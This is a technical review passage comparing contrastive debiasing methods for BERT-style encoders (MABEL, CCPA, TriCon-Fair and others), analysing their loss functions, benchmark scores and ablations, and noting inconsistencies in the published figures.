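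The spread of a model's vectors is also related to how well it predicts text. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the average cosine distance between the vectors of 100,000 passages in several families of language models, including Llama and Qwen. Passages that a model predicted well had more widely spread vectors than passages it predicted badly. Adding a loss that pushes vectors apart during training also improved the models' predictions. This is better evidence than the correlation that spread itself helps, because the correlation could arise if easy passages are also more distinctive.

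Negatives also push vectors apart, but they may not be enough to keep the effective rank high. In image experiments averaged over five runs, *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) found that contrastive training began with a higher effective rank than training without negatives, but the rank stabilised only when the loss included a separate term to control the distribution of the embeddings.

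None of these studies measured a debiased encoder. He and colleagues' experiments on FairFil show that word prediction with BERT's old head fails almost completely, and that classifiers trained on the frozen vectors become less accurate at recognising sentiment, question types and occupations. FairFil may also lose negation, tense or word order, and its effective rank may fall, but both are inferences from how contrastive losses work. Researchers could test them by training classifiers to detect these features in the frozen vectors and by comparing the effective rank before and after filtering.

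## How MABEL protects language ability with added losses

FairFil leaves BERT's parameters alone and adds a filter whose output BERT's language-modelling head cannot use. MABEL ("Method for Attenuating Gender Bias using Entailment Labels"), by He and colleagues, instead retrains BERT itself and keeps word prediction as part of the training. This happens after BERT's pretraining and before any fine-tuning for a task, and it takes less than eight hours on a single graphics processor.

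### Entailment pairs

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A boy is playing football in the park" (the premise) entails "A boy is outdoors" (the hypothesis). The premise contradicts "A boy is asleep" and is neutral towards "A boy is playing with his friends", which may or may not be true. The datasets SNLI and MNLI contain hundreds of thousands of such pairs. According to *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), annotators wrote three sentences for each premise, one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

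He and colleagues kept only entailment pairs with at least one gendered word. That left 112,700 of SNLI's 190,100 pairs, which come from image captions and often mention a man or a woman, and 21,500 of MNLI's 130,900, which cover many genres. They then made a gender-swapped copy of each of these about 134,000 pairs. For example, one copy pairs "A girl is playing football in the park" with "A girl is outdoors". The swap uses FairFil's ten word pairs and their plurals, so it makes the same mistakes as FairFil's swap.

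### A contrastive loss on premise and hypothesis

Let pᵢ and hᵢ be the embeddings of a premise and its hypothesis, and p̂ᵢ and ĥᵢ those of the swapped copies. MABEL's contrastive loss for the pair is

L_CL = −log [ exp(sim(pᵢ, hᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(sim(pᵢ, hⱼ)/τ) + exp(sim(pᵢ, ĥⱼ)/τ) ) ] − (the same logarithm for p̂ᵢ and ĥᵢ)

where sim is cosine similarity, τ is the temperature and j runs over all the pairs in the batch. The loss is low if each premise is much closer to its own hypothesis than to the other hypotheses, original or swapped.

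In FairFil, the encoder can usually find the match from shared vocabulary alone, but in MABEL the match is a sentence that an annotator wrote separately. To connect "playing football in the park" with "outdoors", the encoder has to represent some of what the words mean, so the loss is more likely to preserve sentence-level information.

He et al. also expect this loss to reduce bias, by moving concepts with similar meanings but opposite genders closer together. The formula gives a reason to doubt this, because its sum includes j = i, so "A girl is outdoors" counts as a wrong answer for the premise about the boy. An encoder that ignored gender would give both hypotheses the same embedding. The correct one could contribute at most half of the sum, so the loss for that premise could not fall below log 2, or about 0.69.

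An encoder that records gender can reach a much lower loss. At a temperature of 0.05, which worked best for Gao and colleagues, the correct hypothesis gets a share of 88% if its cosine similarity is only 0.1 higher than that of the swapped hypothesis and the rest of the batch is negligible. The loss is then 0.13. Recording gender stops helping only when the hypothesis has no gendered words, because the swapped copy is then identical and He and colleagues leave it out of the sum.

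This loss can weaken the association between gender and other concepts. Every pair occurs in a male and a female version, so the training data include as many descriptions of girls playing football as of boys, and associating football with boys does not help the encoder find the right hypothesis.

### An alignment loss on similarities

The alignment loss compares each pair with its swapped copy:

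L_AL = (1/m) Σᵢ ( sim(p̂ᵢ, ĥᵢ) − sim(pᵢ, hᵢ) )²

where m is the number of pairs in the batch. Suppose the similarity between premise and hypothesis is 0.80 for the boy and 0.70 for the girl. The loss for this pair is (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.01. Training lowers it by making "outdoors" follow from playing football to the same degree for both.

The loss makes the two similarities equal, but it does not require the swapped embeddings to match the originals. The following two-dimensional embeddings have an alignment loss of zero.

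| Sentence | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A boy is playing football in the park | (1, 0) |
| A boy is outdoors | (0.8, 0.6) |
| A girl is playing football in the park | (0, 1) |
| A girl is outdoors | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The similarity between premise and hypothesis is 0.8 in both versions, but the embedding of each sentence about the boy is at right angles to that of its counterpart about the girl. The contrastive loss is also low, because each premise is closer to its own hypothesis than to the gender-swapped one. An encoder can therefore keep both losses low while still encoding gender perfectly.

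It is unknown how much gender information MABEL's encoder retains, because He and colleagues do not report how well a classifier can recover gender from its vectors. In their two-dimensional plots, words such as "man" and "woman" lie closer together after MABEL than in BERT, whereas SimCSE, which trains on entailment pairs without swaps, separates them into two clusters. Like FairFil's plots, these do not show that the gender information is gone. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* did not test MABEL, but it found that other debiasing methods sometimes increased the gender information inside an encoder while reducing bias in its predictions.

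He et al. also tried two losses meant to pull a sentence and its gender-swapped version together directly. One resembles FairFil's contrastive term, with cosine similarity as the critic. They evaluated the encoders on Bias-NLI, an inference test in which "neutral" is always the right label. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the encoder trained with the FairFil-like loss chose "neutral" for 94.8% of pairs, compared with 98.3% for the default alignment loss.

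The comparison is not quite fair. He and colleagues describe all these encoders as trained on SNLI alone, but the default's scores are identical to those they report elsewhere for training on both SNLI and MNLI. With SNLI alone, the default loss scored 97.3%, still higher than one alternative's 94.8%. The other alternative scored 92.7%, but a sign in its published formula would push swapped hypotheses apart instead of together. If the code has the same sign, the low score is not evidence against pulling them together.

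### Word prediction and the total loss

MABEL's third loss, L_MLM, is the masked language modelling loss from BERT's pretraining, again computed on 15% of the tokens. Of the three losses, only this one uses the language-modelling head. It also acts directly on the vectors of individual tokens, whereas the contrastive and alignment losses compare one vector per sentence.

Masked language modelling can also reduce bias, because it too runs on the swapped sentences. If the hidden word is "he" in one copy and "she" in the other, the best prediction from the rest of the sentence is 50% for each. But training BERT to predict words in gender-balanced text has only a small effect on its own. It lowers SS on StereoSet from 60.28 to 59.61, in results that He and colleagues take from Meade and colleagues.

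The total loss is

L = (1 − α) L_CL + α L_AL + λ L_MLM

with α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1. If L_CL is 0.5, L_AL is 0.01 and L_MLM is 2, the total is 0.475 + 0.0005 + 0.2 = 0.6755, and the alignment loss supplies less than a thousandth of it. What matters in training is how steeply a loss changes, but the alignment loss is weak by that measure too. At a temperature of 0.05 and with an 88% share for the correct hypothesis, the contrastive loss pulls on the similarity between premise and hypothesis more than 200 times as hard.

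### Scores on StereoSet and GLUE

The table gives averages over three runs for MABEL.

| Model | StereoSet LM | StereoSet SS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.17 | 60.28 | 66.86 | 57.25 | 81.8 |
| MABEL | 84.80 | 56.92 | 73.07 | 50.76 | 82.0 |

MABEL predicts words about as well as BERT. Its LM score is only 0.63 points higher, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.39 between runs. Nearly all of the improvement in ICAT comes from the lower stereotype score (SS), which fell from 10.3 to 6.9 points above the neutral value of 50. About a third of the measured preference for stereotypes is therefore gone.

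On GLUE, MABEL gains 1.3 points on CoLA, the grammar task, and 1.0 on STS-B, which measures sentence similarity. Small losses on four of the other six tasks offset part of this. BERT fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI without debiasing averages 82.1, so debiasing lowers performance very little compared with ordinary training on similar data. GLUE is a lenient test, but MABEL also does well with its encoder frozen, averaging 83.81 on SentEval against 83.73 for BERT.

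SEAT gives the opposite result from StereoSet. MABEL's average effect size is 0.499, higher than BERT's 0.354, whereas FairFil had lowered the effect size. He et al. discount SEAT as unreliable because its results vary widely between identical runs and correlate poorly with bias in applications. A higher effect size would also be unsurprising in an encoder that keeps male and female sentences apart.

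He, Xia and colleagues published their code with checkpoints for larger encoders and for RoBERTa. Each arrow in the table goes from the original encoder to the one retrained with MABEL.

| Encoder | LM | SS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 86.54 → 84.93 | 63.24 → 56.76 | 63.62 → 73.45 |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.93 → 87.44 | 66.32 → 60.14 | 59.90 → 69.68 |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.81 → 89.72 | 66.82 → 61.28 | 58.92 → 69.49 |

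SS falls by 5.5 to 6.5 points in these encoders, more than in BERT-base. LM falls by about 1.5 points in two of the three, so MABEL does not always fully preserve word prediction.

### Removing one loss at a time

He et al. retrained MABEL several times, removing one loss at a time. The scores for the full version come from a single checkpoint, so they differ slightly from the averages above. The last column is the share of Bias-NLI pairs that the encoder labels "neutral" after fine-tuning.

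| Version | LM | SS | CrowS-Pairs | Bias-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 84.6 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 98.3% |
| Without masked language modelling | 55.8 | 51.1 | 44.3 | 97.6% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 84.9 | 57.2 | 54.6 | 88.4% |
| Without the alignment loss | 85.0 | 57.3 | 54.2 | 89.0% |

Without the masked language modelling loss, MABEL's LM score drops to just above chance, so its SS of 51.1 doesn't indicate fairness, just as FairFil's 50.93 didn't. Removing either of the other losses leaves the LM score intact but returns Bias-NLI to roughly BERT's 87.9%.

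He et al. think the two drops on Bias-NLI have different causes, with the encoder losing knowledge about sentences without the contrastive loss and becoming less fair without the alignment loss. Bias-NLI cannot confirm this, because its scores reflect both stereotyping and skill at inference.

SimCSE trained on SNLI's entailment pairs, without gender swaps, labels 95.1% of pairs "neutral", so entailment training alone could account for about 7 of the 10 points that separate MABEL from BERT. But the average probability given to "neutral" is 0.799 for BERT, 0.830 for SimCSE and 0.917 for MABEL, so by that measure only about a quarter of the gain appears without debiasing.

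Oddly, MABEL scores 89.0% without the alignment loss, worse than SimCSE, even though it also trains on entailment pairs and its data are balanced by gender. Chance may be part of the reason, since BERT's score on Bias-NLI has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, and He and colleagues report no spread for the ablations. The alignment loss also has a tiny weight, which is another reason to repeat the runs before crediting it with a nine-point improvement.

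StereoSet and Bias-NLI are not unusual in responding so differently to the same change. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, built an entailment test from the same stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people as an existing test based on word probabilities. Across six BERT and RoBERTa models, each in an original and two debiased versions, no way of scoring the entailment test explained more than 33% of the variance in the word-probability scores. Debiasing RoBERTa-base on Twitter data, for example, lowered its bias score from 69.2 to 54.3 on word probabilities but raised it from 73.5 to 77.7 on entailment. Different ways of scoring the entailment test also often gave conflicting results, and Felkner and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test.

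### The choice of sentence pairs

The training data affect language ability as much as some of the losses do. He et al. replaced the entailment pairs with other kinds of pairs. They presumably kept the masked language modelling loss throughout, since the language modelling score (LM) never came near 55.8, its value without that loss.

| Training pairs | Number | LM | SS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
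| Entailment, SNLI and MNLI (default) | 134,200 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 74.0 |
| Entailment, MNLI only | 21,500 | 85.8 | 55.7 | 76.1 |
| Entailment, SNLI only | 112,700 | 84.1 | 58.9 | 69.1 |
| Neutral, SNLI | 126,600 | 82.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| Contradiction, SNLI | 127,200 | 76.9 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 23,900 | 76.9 | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| Machine-made paraphrases (ParaNMT) | 1,300,000 | 79.3 | 57.8 | 67.0 |
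| Generic sentences with dropout | not given | 78.4 | 57.3 | 67.0 |

For the generic sentences, He and colleagues used FairFil's training corpora. These contain no pairs, so the encoder processes each sentence twice with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its internal values. The two slightly different embeddings of the same sentence form the positive pair.

SNLI gives the clearest comparison because its premises are image captions whatever the label. Pairing them with contradictions instead of entailments lowers LM by 7.2 points. A contrastive loss on contradictions trains the encoder to place "A boy is playing football" near "A boy is asleep", which requires it to ignore the difference between the two. Gao and colleagues found the same order without debiasing. The correlation between the encoder's similarities and human ratings, multiplied by 100, was 84.9 after training on entailment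 pairs, 82.9 on neutral pairs and 77.6 on contradiction pairs.

Shared vocabulary may explain why paraphrases protect LM less well than entailment pairs. Gao and colleagues measured a word overlap of 39% for entailment pairs, 55% for ParaNMT and 60% for QQP, while dropout pairs use the same sentence twice. The more words a pair shares, the less an encoder has to rely on meaning to match the two sentences. Genre could also matter, because QQP consists of questions, and training the masked language modelling head on questions may prepare it poorly for StereoSet's statements.

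Training on MNLI gives the best LM and SS scores with only a sixth of the default data. He and colleagues suggest that MNLI's varied vocabulary helps. Its smaller size might also help, since fewer pairs mean fewer updates that could damage BERT if the number of epochs is the same. But QQP is about as small and gives one of the lowest LM scores. On CrowS-Pairs, the MNLI version scores 53.8, further from 50 than the default's 50.8, and it labels only 92.7% of Bias-NLI pairs "neutral".

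### More debiasing pressure

He et al. tried three values of α, the weight that balances the alignment and contrastive losses. Two of the published SS scores do not match the ICAT scores beside them, so the table also gives the SS calculated from LM and ICAT.

| α | LM | SS as published | SS implied by ICAT | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.29 | 59.67 | 59.67 | 68.80 |
| 0.05 | 84.54 | 56.73 | 56.25 | 73.98 |
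| 0.1 | 83.34 | 56.94 | 56.49 | 72.52 |

The implied value for α = 0.05 is almost certainly correct, because the published checkpoint has an SS of 56.25. For α = 0.1, the published 56.94 may be 56.49 with the last two digits swapped.

Raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 improves SS by 3.4 points and lowers LM by 0.75 points. Doubling it to 0.1 lowers LM by another 1.2 points and does not improve SS, whichever column is right. He et al. write that a larger α gives a fairer stereotype score, but their results support this only up to 0.05.

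Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 also reduces SS, from 59.71 to 56.25, and lowers LM only slightly, from 85.13 to 84.54. Batch size matters less than the theory of contrastive losses might suggest. LM is 82.4 with batches of 64 and 84.6 with batches of 128 or 256, while SS is best at 128. Gao and colleagues likewise found that SimCSE was not sensitive to batch size, probably because it starts from a pretrained encoder.

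He and colleagues chose these settings by their scores on StereoSet, which is also the benchmark for their main result. The ICAT of 73.98 for the chosen settings is therefore likely to be slightly too high, and the average over three runs is lower, at 73.07.

### Restoring information or keeping the head compatible

MABEL scored well on SentEval when trained without masked language modelling, which is evidence that head mismatch accounts for much of its low LM score. Two other tests with frozen encoders also support this explanation.

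| Test with frozen encoder | BERT | MABEL without MLM | MABEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentEval average | 83.73 | 84.56 | 83.81 |
| Occupation from biography, accuracy (%) | 79.63 | 80.68 | 80.98 |
| Bias-NLI, labelled "neutral" (%) | 51.2 | 85.3 | 83.7 |

Adding masked language modelling slightly lowers two of the three scores and raises the third by 0.3 points, so a large part of its effect on LM probably comes from compatibility with the head.

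Related work on SimCSE found a similar small trade-off. Gao and colleagues added masked language modelling with a weight of 0.1 to keep the encoder from losing information about individual words. The average score on tasks like those in SentEval rose from 85.8 to 86.2, but agreement with human similarity ratings fell from 86.2 to 85.7. *InfoCSE* (2022) reports comparable gains on such tasks, without the drop in similarity scores, from moving word prediction to a separate auxiliary network.

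Compatibility may not be the whole explanation. All the tests in the table use one vector per sentence, whereas the head predicts a hidden word from the vector at that word's position. Without masked language modelling, MABEL has no loss that directly protects those token vectors, so they could lose information that SentEval does not test. The experiments with contradictions and duplicate questions also suggest some real loss. The head was trained alongside the encoder in those experiments too, so a mismatch between the two is a less likely reason for LM scores of only 76.9.

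One could separate the two effects by freezing the encoder trained without masked language modelling, training a new head on it and measuring the LM score again. A score near 84 would mean that the encoder still held the information and only the old head had failed. He et al. do not report this experiment.

### Words, genders and languages outside the training data

MABEL's word list has the same gaps as FairFil's, so it balances male and female versions only for the listed words. He et al. acknowledge that the list is incomplete and suggest replacing it with a model that rewrites sentences automatically, which could also cover attributes other than gender.

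The pairs also treat gender as binary, so the training does nothing specific for people who are neither men nor women. All the experiments are in English. In Spanish or German, where nouns and adjectives can have grammatical gender, a swap would have to change more than the words for people. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs reflect mainly North American stereotypes, so MABEL's scores on them are weak evidence about bias elsewhere.

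## Later ways of protecting language ability

MABEL protects BERT's ability to predict masked words by continuing to train with the masked-language-modelling loss during debiasing. Several later contrastive methods keep that loss but use different sentence pairs. Other methods limit how much the encoder can change from the original, or adjust how its vectors align with the language-modelling head.

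FairFil's failure at word prediction might have come from a coding error, because He and colleagues had written their own version of the method. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer*, ran code that Cheng and colleagues had supplied. They obtained an LM score of 48.78 and an SS of 46.44, again close to random picking, so the failure very probably comes from the method itself.

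### CCPA: pushing pairs apart, then pulling them together

Li and colleagues call their method CCPA, for "Contrastive learning with Continuous Prompt Augmentation". A gender swap changes only a few words, so the two versions of a sentence have similar embeddings from the start. Li and colleagues argue that an encoder easily learns to remove such small differences and then performs poorly on new sentences that differ more. CCPA therefore makes the pairs harder before training the encoder on them. It uses FairFil's ten word pairs and 10,510 sentences from the same corpora.

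In the first stage, BERT stays frozen while a small network learns a continuous prompt, which is a short series of vectors placed in front of a sentence as if they were words. The same prompt goes in front of "The nurse said he was tired" and its swap. The loss is

L_PT = cos(z, z′) + α D(z)

where z and z′ are the embeddings of the two prompted sentences and α is 0.005. Lowering the first term pushes the pair apart. D is the Mahalanobis distance from the embeddings of ordinary sentences, which measures a shift relative to the normal variation in its direction. A shift of 1 counts as 0.5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 2, but as 10 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. This discourages prompts that produce vectors unlike any that BERT returns for real text.

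The second stage freezes the prompt and trains BERT to bring the prompted pairs back together, using a contrastive loss with cosine similarity as the critic. Training also includes a masked language modelling loss with a weight of 1. On StereoSet, CCPA scores within 0.4 points of MABEL on both LM and SS, with far less training text. The table shows results with parts of the method removed. The prompt has three vectors unless stated otherwise.

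| Version of CCPA | LM | SS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.44 | 56.61 | 73.28 | 51.57 |
| Full, nine prompt vectors | 82.62 | 54.80 | 74.68 | 49.06 |
| Without the Mahalanobis term | 78.94 | 56.13 | 69.26 | 50.31 |
| Without masked language modelling | 79.34 | 57.31 | 67.75 | 47.17 |
| Without prompts | 81.32 | 54.82 | 73.48 | 60.38 |
| Without prompts or masked language modelling | 61.85 | 53.98 | 56.92 | 34.59 |

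Prompts without the Mahalanobis term leave BERT worse at predicting words than no prompts. Removing masked language modelling lowers the LM score by 5.1 points with prompts and by 19.5 points without them. This may be because BERT learns some of the changes as a response to the prompt, so they have less effect on StereoSet's sentences if those sentences are given without a prompt.

The evidence that prompts improve debiasing is weaker. The version without them has a slightly higher ICAT than the full version with three vectors. Prompts improve the results on SEAT, where the average effect size falls from 0.347 to 0.249, and on CrowS-Pairs. But every CrowS-Pairs score that Li and colleagues measured corresponds to a whole number out of 159 pairs, although the dataset has 262 gender pairs. With 159 pairs, a score near 50 has a standard deviation of about 4 points from chance alone.

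CCPA protects language ability better in some encoders than in others. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, LM fell from 84.75 to 81.91, and Li and colleagues suggest that too much debiasing damaged the meaning of the original vectors. On a small ELECTRA model, LM fell only from 85.12 to 84.63, while SS improved from 58.15 to 52.97.

### Stereotypes as negatives

CCPA still relies on swapped sentences, including nonsensical ones such as "he gave birth to me". To improve these sentences, *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses a large language model to add context and filters out poor examples by semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain their meaning is. It then fine-tunes on the remaining text without a contrastive loss.

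Park, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning as a Polarizer*, reverse what a sentence claims about a group instead of swapping the group words. Their anchors are social media posts from a dataset in which annotators had spelled out the stereotype behind each post. The annotation is the negative, and the positive is a sentence with the opposite meaning, written by ChatGPT. For example, the writer of one post demands daily squats from all girls. The negative is "women must stay thin", and the positive is "Women should not be obligated to stay thin".

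With a for the anchor, p for the positive and n for the negative, the contrastive loss is the average over a batch of

max( 0, 0.9 − cos(a, p) + cos(a, n) )

If the anchor's similarity is 0.7 to the positive and 0.5 to the negative, the loss is 0.7. The loss reaches zero only when the similarity to the positive is at least 0.9 higher than the similarity to the negative. Even if the positive had the same direction as the anchor, the negative would have to be at least 84 degrees from both.

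This requirement is hard to meet when two sentences share most of their words. It trains the encoder to record negation, which a loss with random negatives barely does because of feature suppression. However, annotators wrote all the negatives and ChatGPT wrote all the positives, so the encoder might also tell them apart by style.

To preserve language ability, Park and colleagues add a maximum-likelihood loss on the stereotype-free sentences. They apply it to the average of a sentence's token vectors, whereas masked language modelling trains the vector at each hidden word's position, which is the one the head uses on StereoSet. This may partly explain why the LM score falls on all four encoders.

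| Encoder | LM | SS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.17 → 81.22 | 60.28 → 54.16 | 66.86 → 74.45 |
| BERT-large | 86.54 → 74.85 | 63.24 → 50.65 | 63.62 → 73.87 |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.93 → 75.96 | 66.32 → 51.28 | 59.90 → 74.01 |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.81 → 84.21 | 66.82 → 58.10 | 58.92 → 70.56 |

RoBERTa-base gains 14 ICAT points, but the share of comparisons in which it scores the unrelated word higher rises from 11% to 24%. This damage could account for some of the improvement in SS. If the model's choices were random on a third of the items and unchanged on the rest, LM would fall to about 76 and SS to about 61. By this estimate, random choices account for roughly a third of the drop in SS.

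Two further experiments cast doubt on whether the contrastive loss works as intended. In the first, Park and colleagues swapped the positives and negatives on BERT-base, so that training pulled the posts towards the stereotypes. SS moved even closer to the neutral score of 50, reaching 51.33, while LM fell to 70.0. They conclude that the distance between stereotyped and stereotype-free sentences matters for debiasing, and that the fairer sentences should be near the anchor to preserve language ability. But if pulling posts towards stereotypes also brings SS close to 50, such a score is weak evidence that the encoder has become less stereotyped.

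The second experiment trained RoBERTa-base on the stereotype-free sentences with only the maximum-likelihood loss. SS was 48.83 and LM was 72.64, compared with 50.81 and 73.11 with both losses. The maximum-likelihood loss alone therefore removed nearly all of the measured preference for stereotypes. Park and colleagues report no run with only the contrastive loss, so it is unknown how much language ability the maximum-likelihood loss protects.

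### TriCon-Fair: separate terms for pulling and pushing

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TriCon-Fair*, return to sentences that differ only in the group, but also use stereotypes as negatives. They build their training data from CrowS-Pairs. The more stereotypical sentence of a pair is the anchor and the less stereotypical one is the positive. A frozen language model writes the negative, a version that reinforces the stereotype and changes a core element such as a profession or an ability. The contrastive loss for one triplet is

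L = −log σ( (s₊ − 0.5) / τ ) − β log[ 1 − σ( (s₋ − 0.2) / τ ) ]

where s₊ and s₋ are the anchor's cosine similarities to the positive and the negative, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), τ is 0.05 and β is a weight. The total loss adds a language-modelling loss with a weight of 1.

TriCon-Fair's pull and push terms have separate targets, whereas InfoNCE depends only on differences between similarities. If s₊ is 0.6 and s₋ is 0.3, InfoNCE with the same temperature and a single negative is only 0.002, so training would almost stop. In TriCon-Fair, the pull term is 0.13 and the push term is 2.13 before weighting, so training continues to push the negative away.

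The pull term may have little effect in practice. Two sentences that differ in one group word probably already have a similarity well above 0.5, and at 0.9 the term is only 0.0003. The loss would then mostly push apart two stereotyped sentences, since the anchor is itself the stereotyped half of its pair. This could help the encoder keep differences in profession or ability, but it is less clear why it would make the encoder fairer.

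On BERT, TriCon-Fair has an LM score of 82.89 and a gender SS of 55.68, so its ICAT for gender is 82.89 × 44.32 / 50 = 73.5. MABEL's published ICAT, which also covers only gender, is 73.07. The same table lists 72.05 for TriCon-Fair, but that figure is not comparable with MABEL's because Lyu and colleagues calculated it from the average SS for gender, race and religion.

Averaging SS before calculating ICAT can also hide bias, because scores above and below 50 cancel out. For Llama 2, a generative model with seven billion parameters, Lyu and colleagues report an SS of 52.53 for gender, 45.47 for race and 56.12 for religion. The average is 51.4, which gives the published ICAT of 89.95. Calculating ICAT separately for each category and then averaging gives 84.4.

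The method also works on GPT-2, with next-word prediction replacing masked language modelling. GPT-2's gender SS fell from 62.65 to 55.43, while its LM score fell only from 91.01 to 90.58.

Without the language-modelling loss, TriCon-Fair's LM score on BERT drops to 80.10. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of figures for the full model. It is 2.8 points using the main results, which list an LM of 82.89 and an ICAT of 72.05, and 4.1 points using the ablation, which lists 84.17 and 72.30. The 84.17 is exactly the score of untreated BERT, which suggests a copying error, and the ICAT of 72.30 doesn't follow from it with either the gender SS or the average SS.

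### How much protection a word-prediction loss gives

Removing the word-prediction loss does much less damage in some methods than in others.

| Method, on BERT-base | LM with word-prediction loss | LM without it |
|---|---|---|
| MABEL | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| CCPA, no prompts | 81.3 | 61.9 |
| CCPA | 84.4 | 79.3 |
| TriCon-Fair | 82.9 or 84.2 | 80.1 |

The amount of training may explain part of the difference. MABEL learns from about 134,000 pairs and their swapped copies, while TriCon-Fair uses CrowS-Pairs, which has only 1,508 pairs, so it may change BERT less. Lyu and colleagues don't give the number of epochs, so this is hard to check. The amount of training cannot explain the difference between the two versions of CCPA, which use the same sentences.

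The choice of words to predict also matters. In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT for three epochs with only pronouns masked. Its LM score was 72.85 afterwards, more than 11 points below the original BERT's. A head trained to predict only "he", "she" and similar words can apparently get worse at choosing between "soft" and "fish". MABEL and CCPA avoid this by masking 15% of all tokens.

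### Staying close to the original model

Another way to protect an encoder is to penalise changes to its vectors. Context-Debias, which Kaneko and Bollegala published in 2021, is an example from outside contrastive learning. It fine-tunes the encoder to remove the gender component from the embeddings of stereotyped words, such as occupations, and adds a penalty for changing other embeddings. In its simplest form, such a penalty is

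L_stay = Σ_w ‖ e(w) − e₀(w) ‖²

where e₀(w) is a word's original embedding and e(w) is the new one.

This penalty discourages mismatch between the vectors and the old head, and computing it doesn't require the head. For example, swapping the two entries of the vector (2, 0) gives a penalty of 8. When the penalty is small, the old head can still use the vectors.

However, the penalty measures only the size of a change, so it can be small even when the encoder loses a useful feature. If an encoder marks negation with +0.1 or −0.1 in one direction, setting that value to zero adds only 0.01 per vector to the penalty. The penalty also preserves bias in the words it covers, because it applies equally to useful and unwanted information. Scores listed by Xu and colleagues are consistent with Context-Debias changing little. Its LM is 85.42, slightly above BERT's, and its SS is 59.35, less than a point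 below BERT's.

A stricter option is to freeze the encoder and train only a small addition to it. Co²PT trains prompts with a contrastive loss on swapped pairs. *Mitigating social biases of pre-trained language models* (2024) uses an adapter, a small trainable module added to the frozen model. The method first enlarges the differences between the paired sentences, much as CCPA does, then trains the adapter contrastively. The paper reports that this reduces gender and racial bias in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa while retaining language ability.

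Freezing guarantees that a developer can recover the original model by removing the addition, but not that the model works well with the addition in place. FairFil also leaves BERT frozen, yet its word prediction fails almost completely. The position of the addition probably matters. FairFil's filter replaces the vectors that the prediction head would have received, while a prompt enters at the input and its effects pass through BERT's own layers. ADEPT, another prompt-based method in Xu and colleagues' comparison, has an LM of 86.37 and an SS of 58.70, so prompts can leave word prediction intact, though ADEPT reduces bias only modestly.

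*Acmite* (2026) goes further and switches its adapter off for most unrelated inputs. It debiases a frozen generative model with an adapter based on mutual information. Before the model processes an input x, Acmite compares the input's embedding with those of stored stereotype-related texts Bᵢ, and it uses the adapter only if

maxᵢ cos( e(x), e(Bᵢ) ) ≥ τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. Below the threshold, the output is exactly that of the original model, so debiasing cannot harm it. The protection depends on the comparison being accurate. A biased question that resembles none of the stored texts gets no debiasing, and a harmless one that resembles them may get a worse answer. A sentence and its gender-swapped version could also fall on different sides of the threshold, in which case only one of them would pass through the adapter.

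### Neural collapse

Xu and colleagues look for a property that debiased models have in common, and they find it in the relation between an encoder's vectors and its language-modelling head. Let w_c be the head's vector of weights for word c, μ_c the encoder's average output at positions where c is the correct word, and μ the average of μ_c over all words. The alignment of word c is the cosine similarity

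a_c = cos( w_c, μ_c − μ )

Xu and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of a_c over 425 gendered words, such as "father", "actress" and "nephew". A lower value means the head's vectors and the encoder's outputs line up more uniformly across these words. On MABEL's training data, the value is 0.096 for BERT and 0.070 for MABEL. It also falls from about 0.06 to 0.056 with BEC, which fine-tunes on a gender-balanced corpus, and ASE, which adds fairness terms while training for a particular task.

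The name for this comes from neural collapse, a pattern first observed in classifiers trained almost to zero error. The outputs for each class gather around their average, the averages spread out evenly, and each average lines up with the classifier's weights for its class. Word prediction is classification with one class per word. Only the alignment with the weights appears consistently in the debiased models. Relative to the distance between words, the outputs for each gendered word become less spread out in MABEL but more spread out in BEC and ASE.

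Xu and colleagues argue that debiasing mainly changes gendered words. Their measurements for MABEL support this, since the standard deviation of alignment over the whole vocabulary rises slightly, from 0.056 to 0.064. But for ASE it falls by 0.013 over the whole vocabulary and by only 0.007 over gendered words, so more uniform alignment is not always specific to gender.

Despite the name, this is different from dimensional collapse, in which embeddings vary in too few directions. Suppose the head's vector for "he" is (1, 0), and the encoder returns (1, 0.5) before "he" in one sentence and (1, −0.5) in another. Their average is (1, 0), so if μ is zero the alignment is perfect, yet the second entry still distinguishes the two sentences. Uniform alignment does not require the outputs for each word to become identical, which would erase what they encode about the rest of the sentence.

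Uniform alignment does not require removing gender information. The vectors for "he" and "she" can be equally well aligned with the head and still point in different directions. In Xu and colleagues' plots, "mother", "father", "herself" and "himself" form more distinct clusters when training encourages uniform alignment. Uniform alignment reduces stereotyping, possibly because some gendered words are no longer easier for the head to recognise than others, but Xu and colleagues do not derive the effect from theory.

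To encourage the pattern, they add the standard deviation to a method's usual loss:

L = L_original + α · std( a_c ), over gendered words c

The term rewards equal alignment, whether it is high or low. If four words have alignments of 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.15. It would be zero if all four were 0.3, but also if all four were 0, and then the head could hardly recognise the words from the outputs. The original loss therefore has to keep word prediction accurate.

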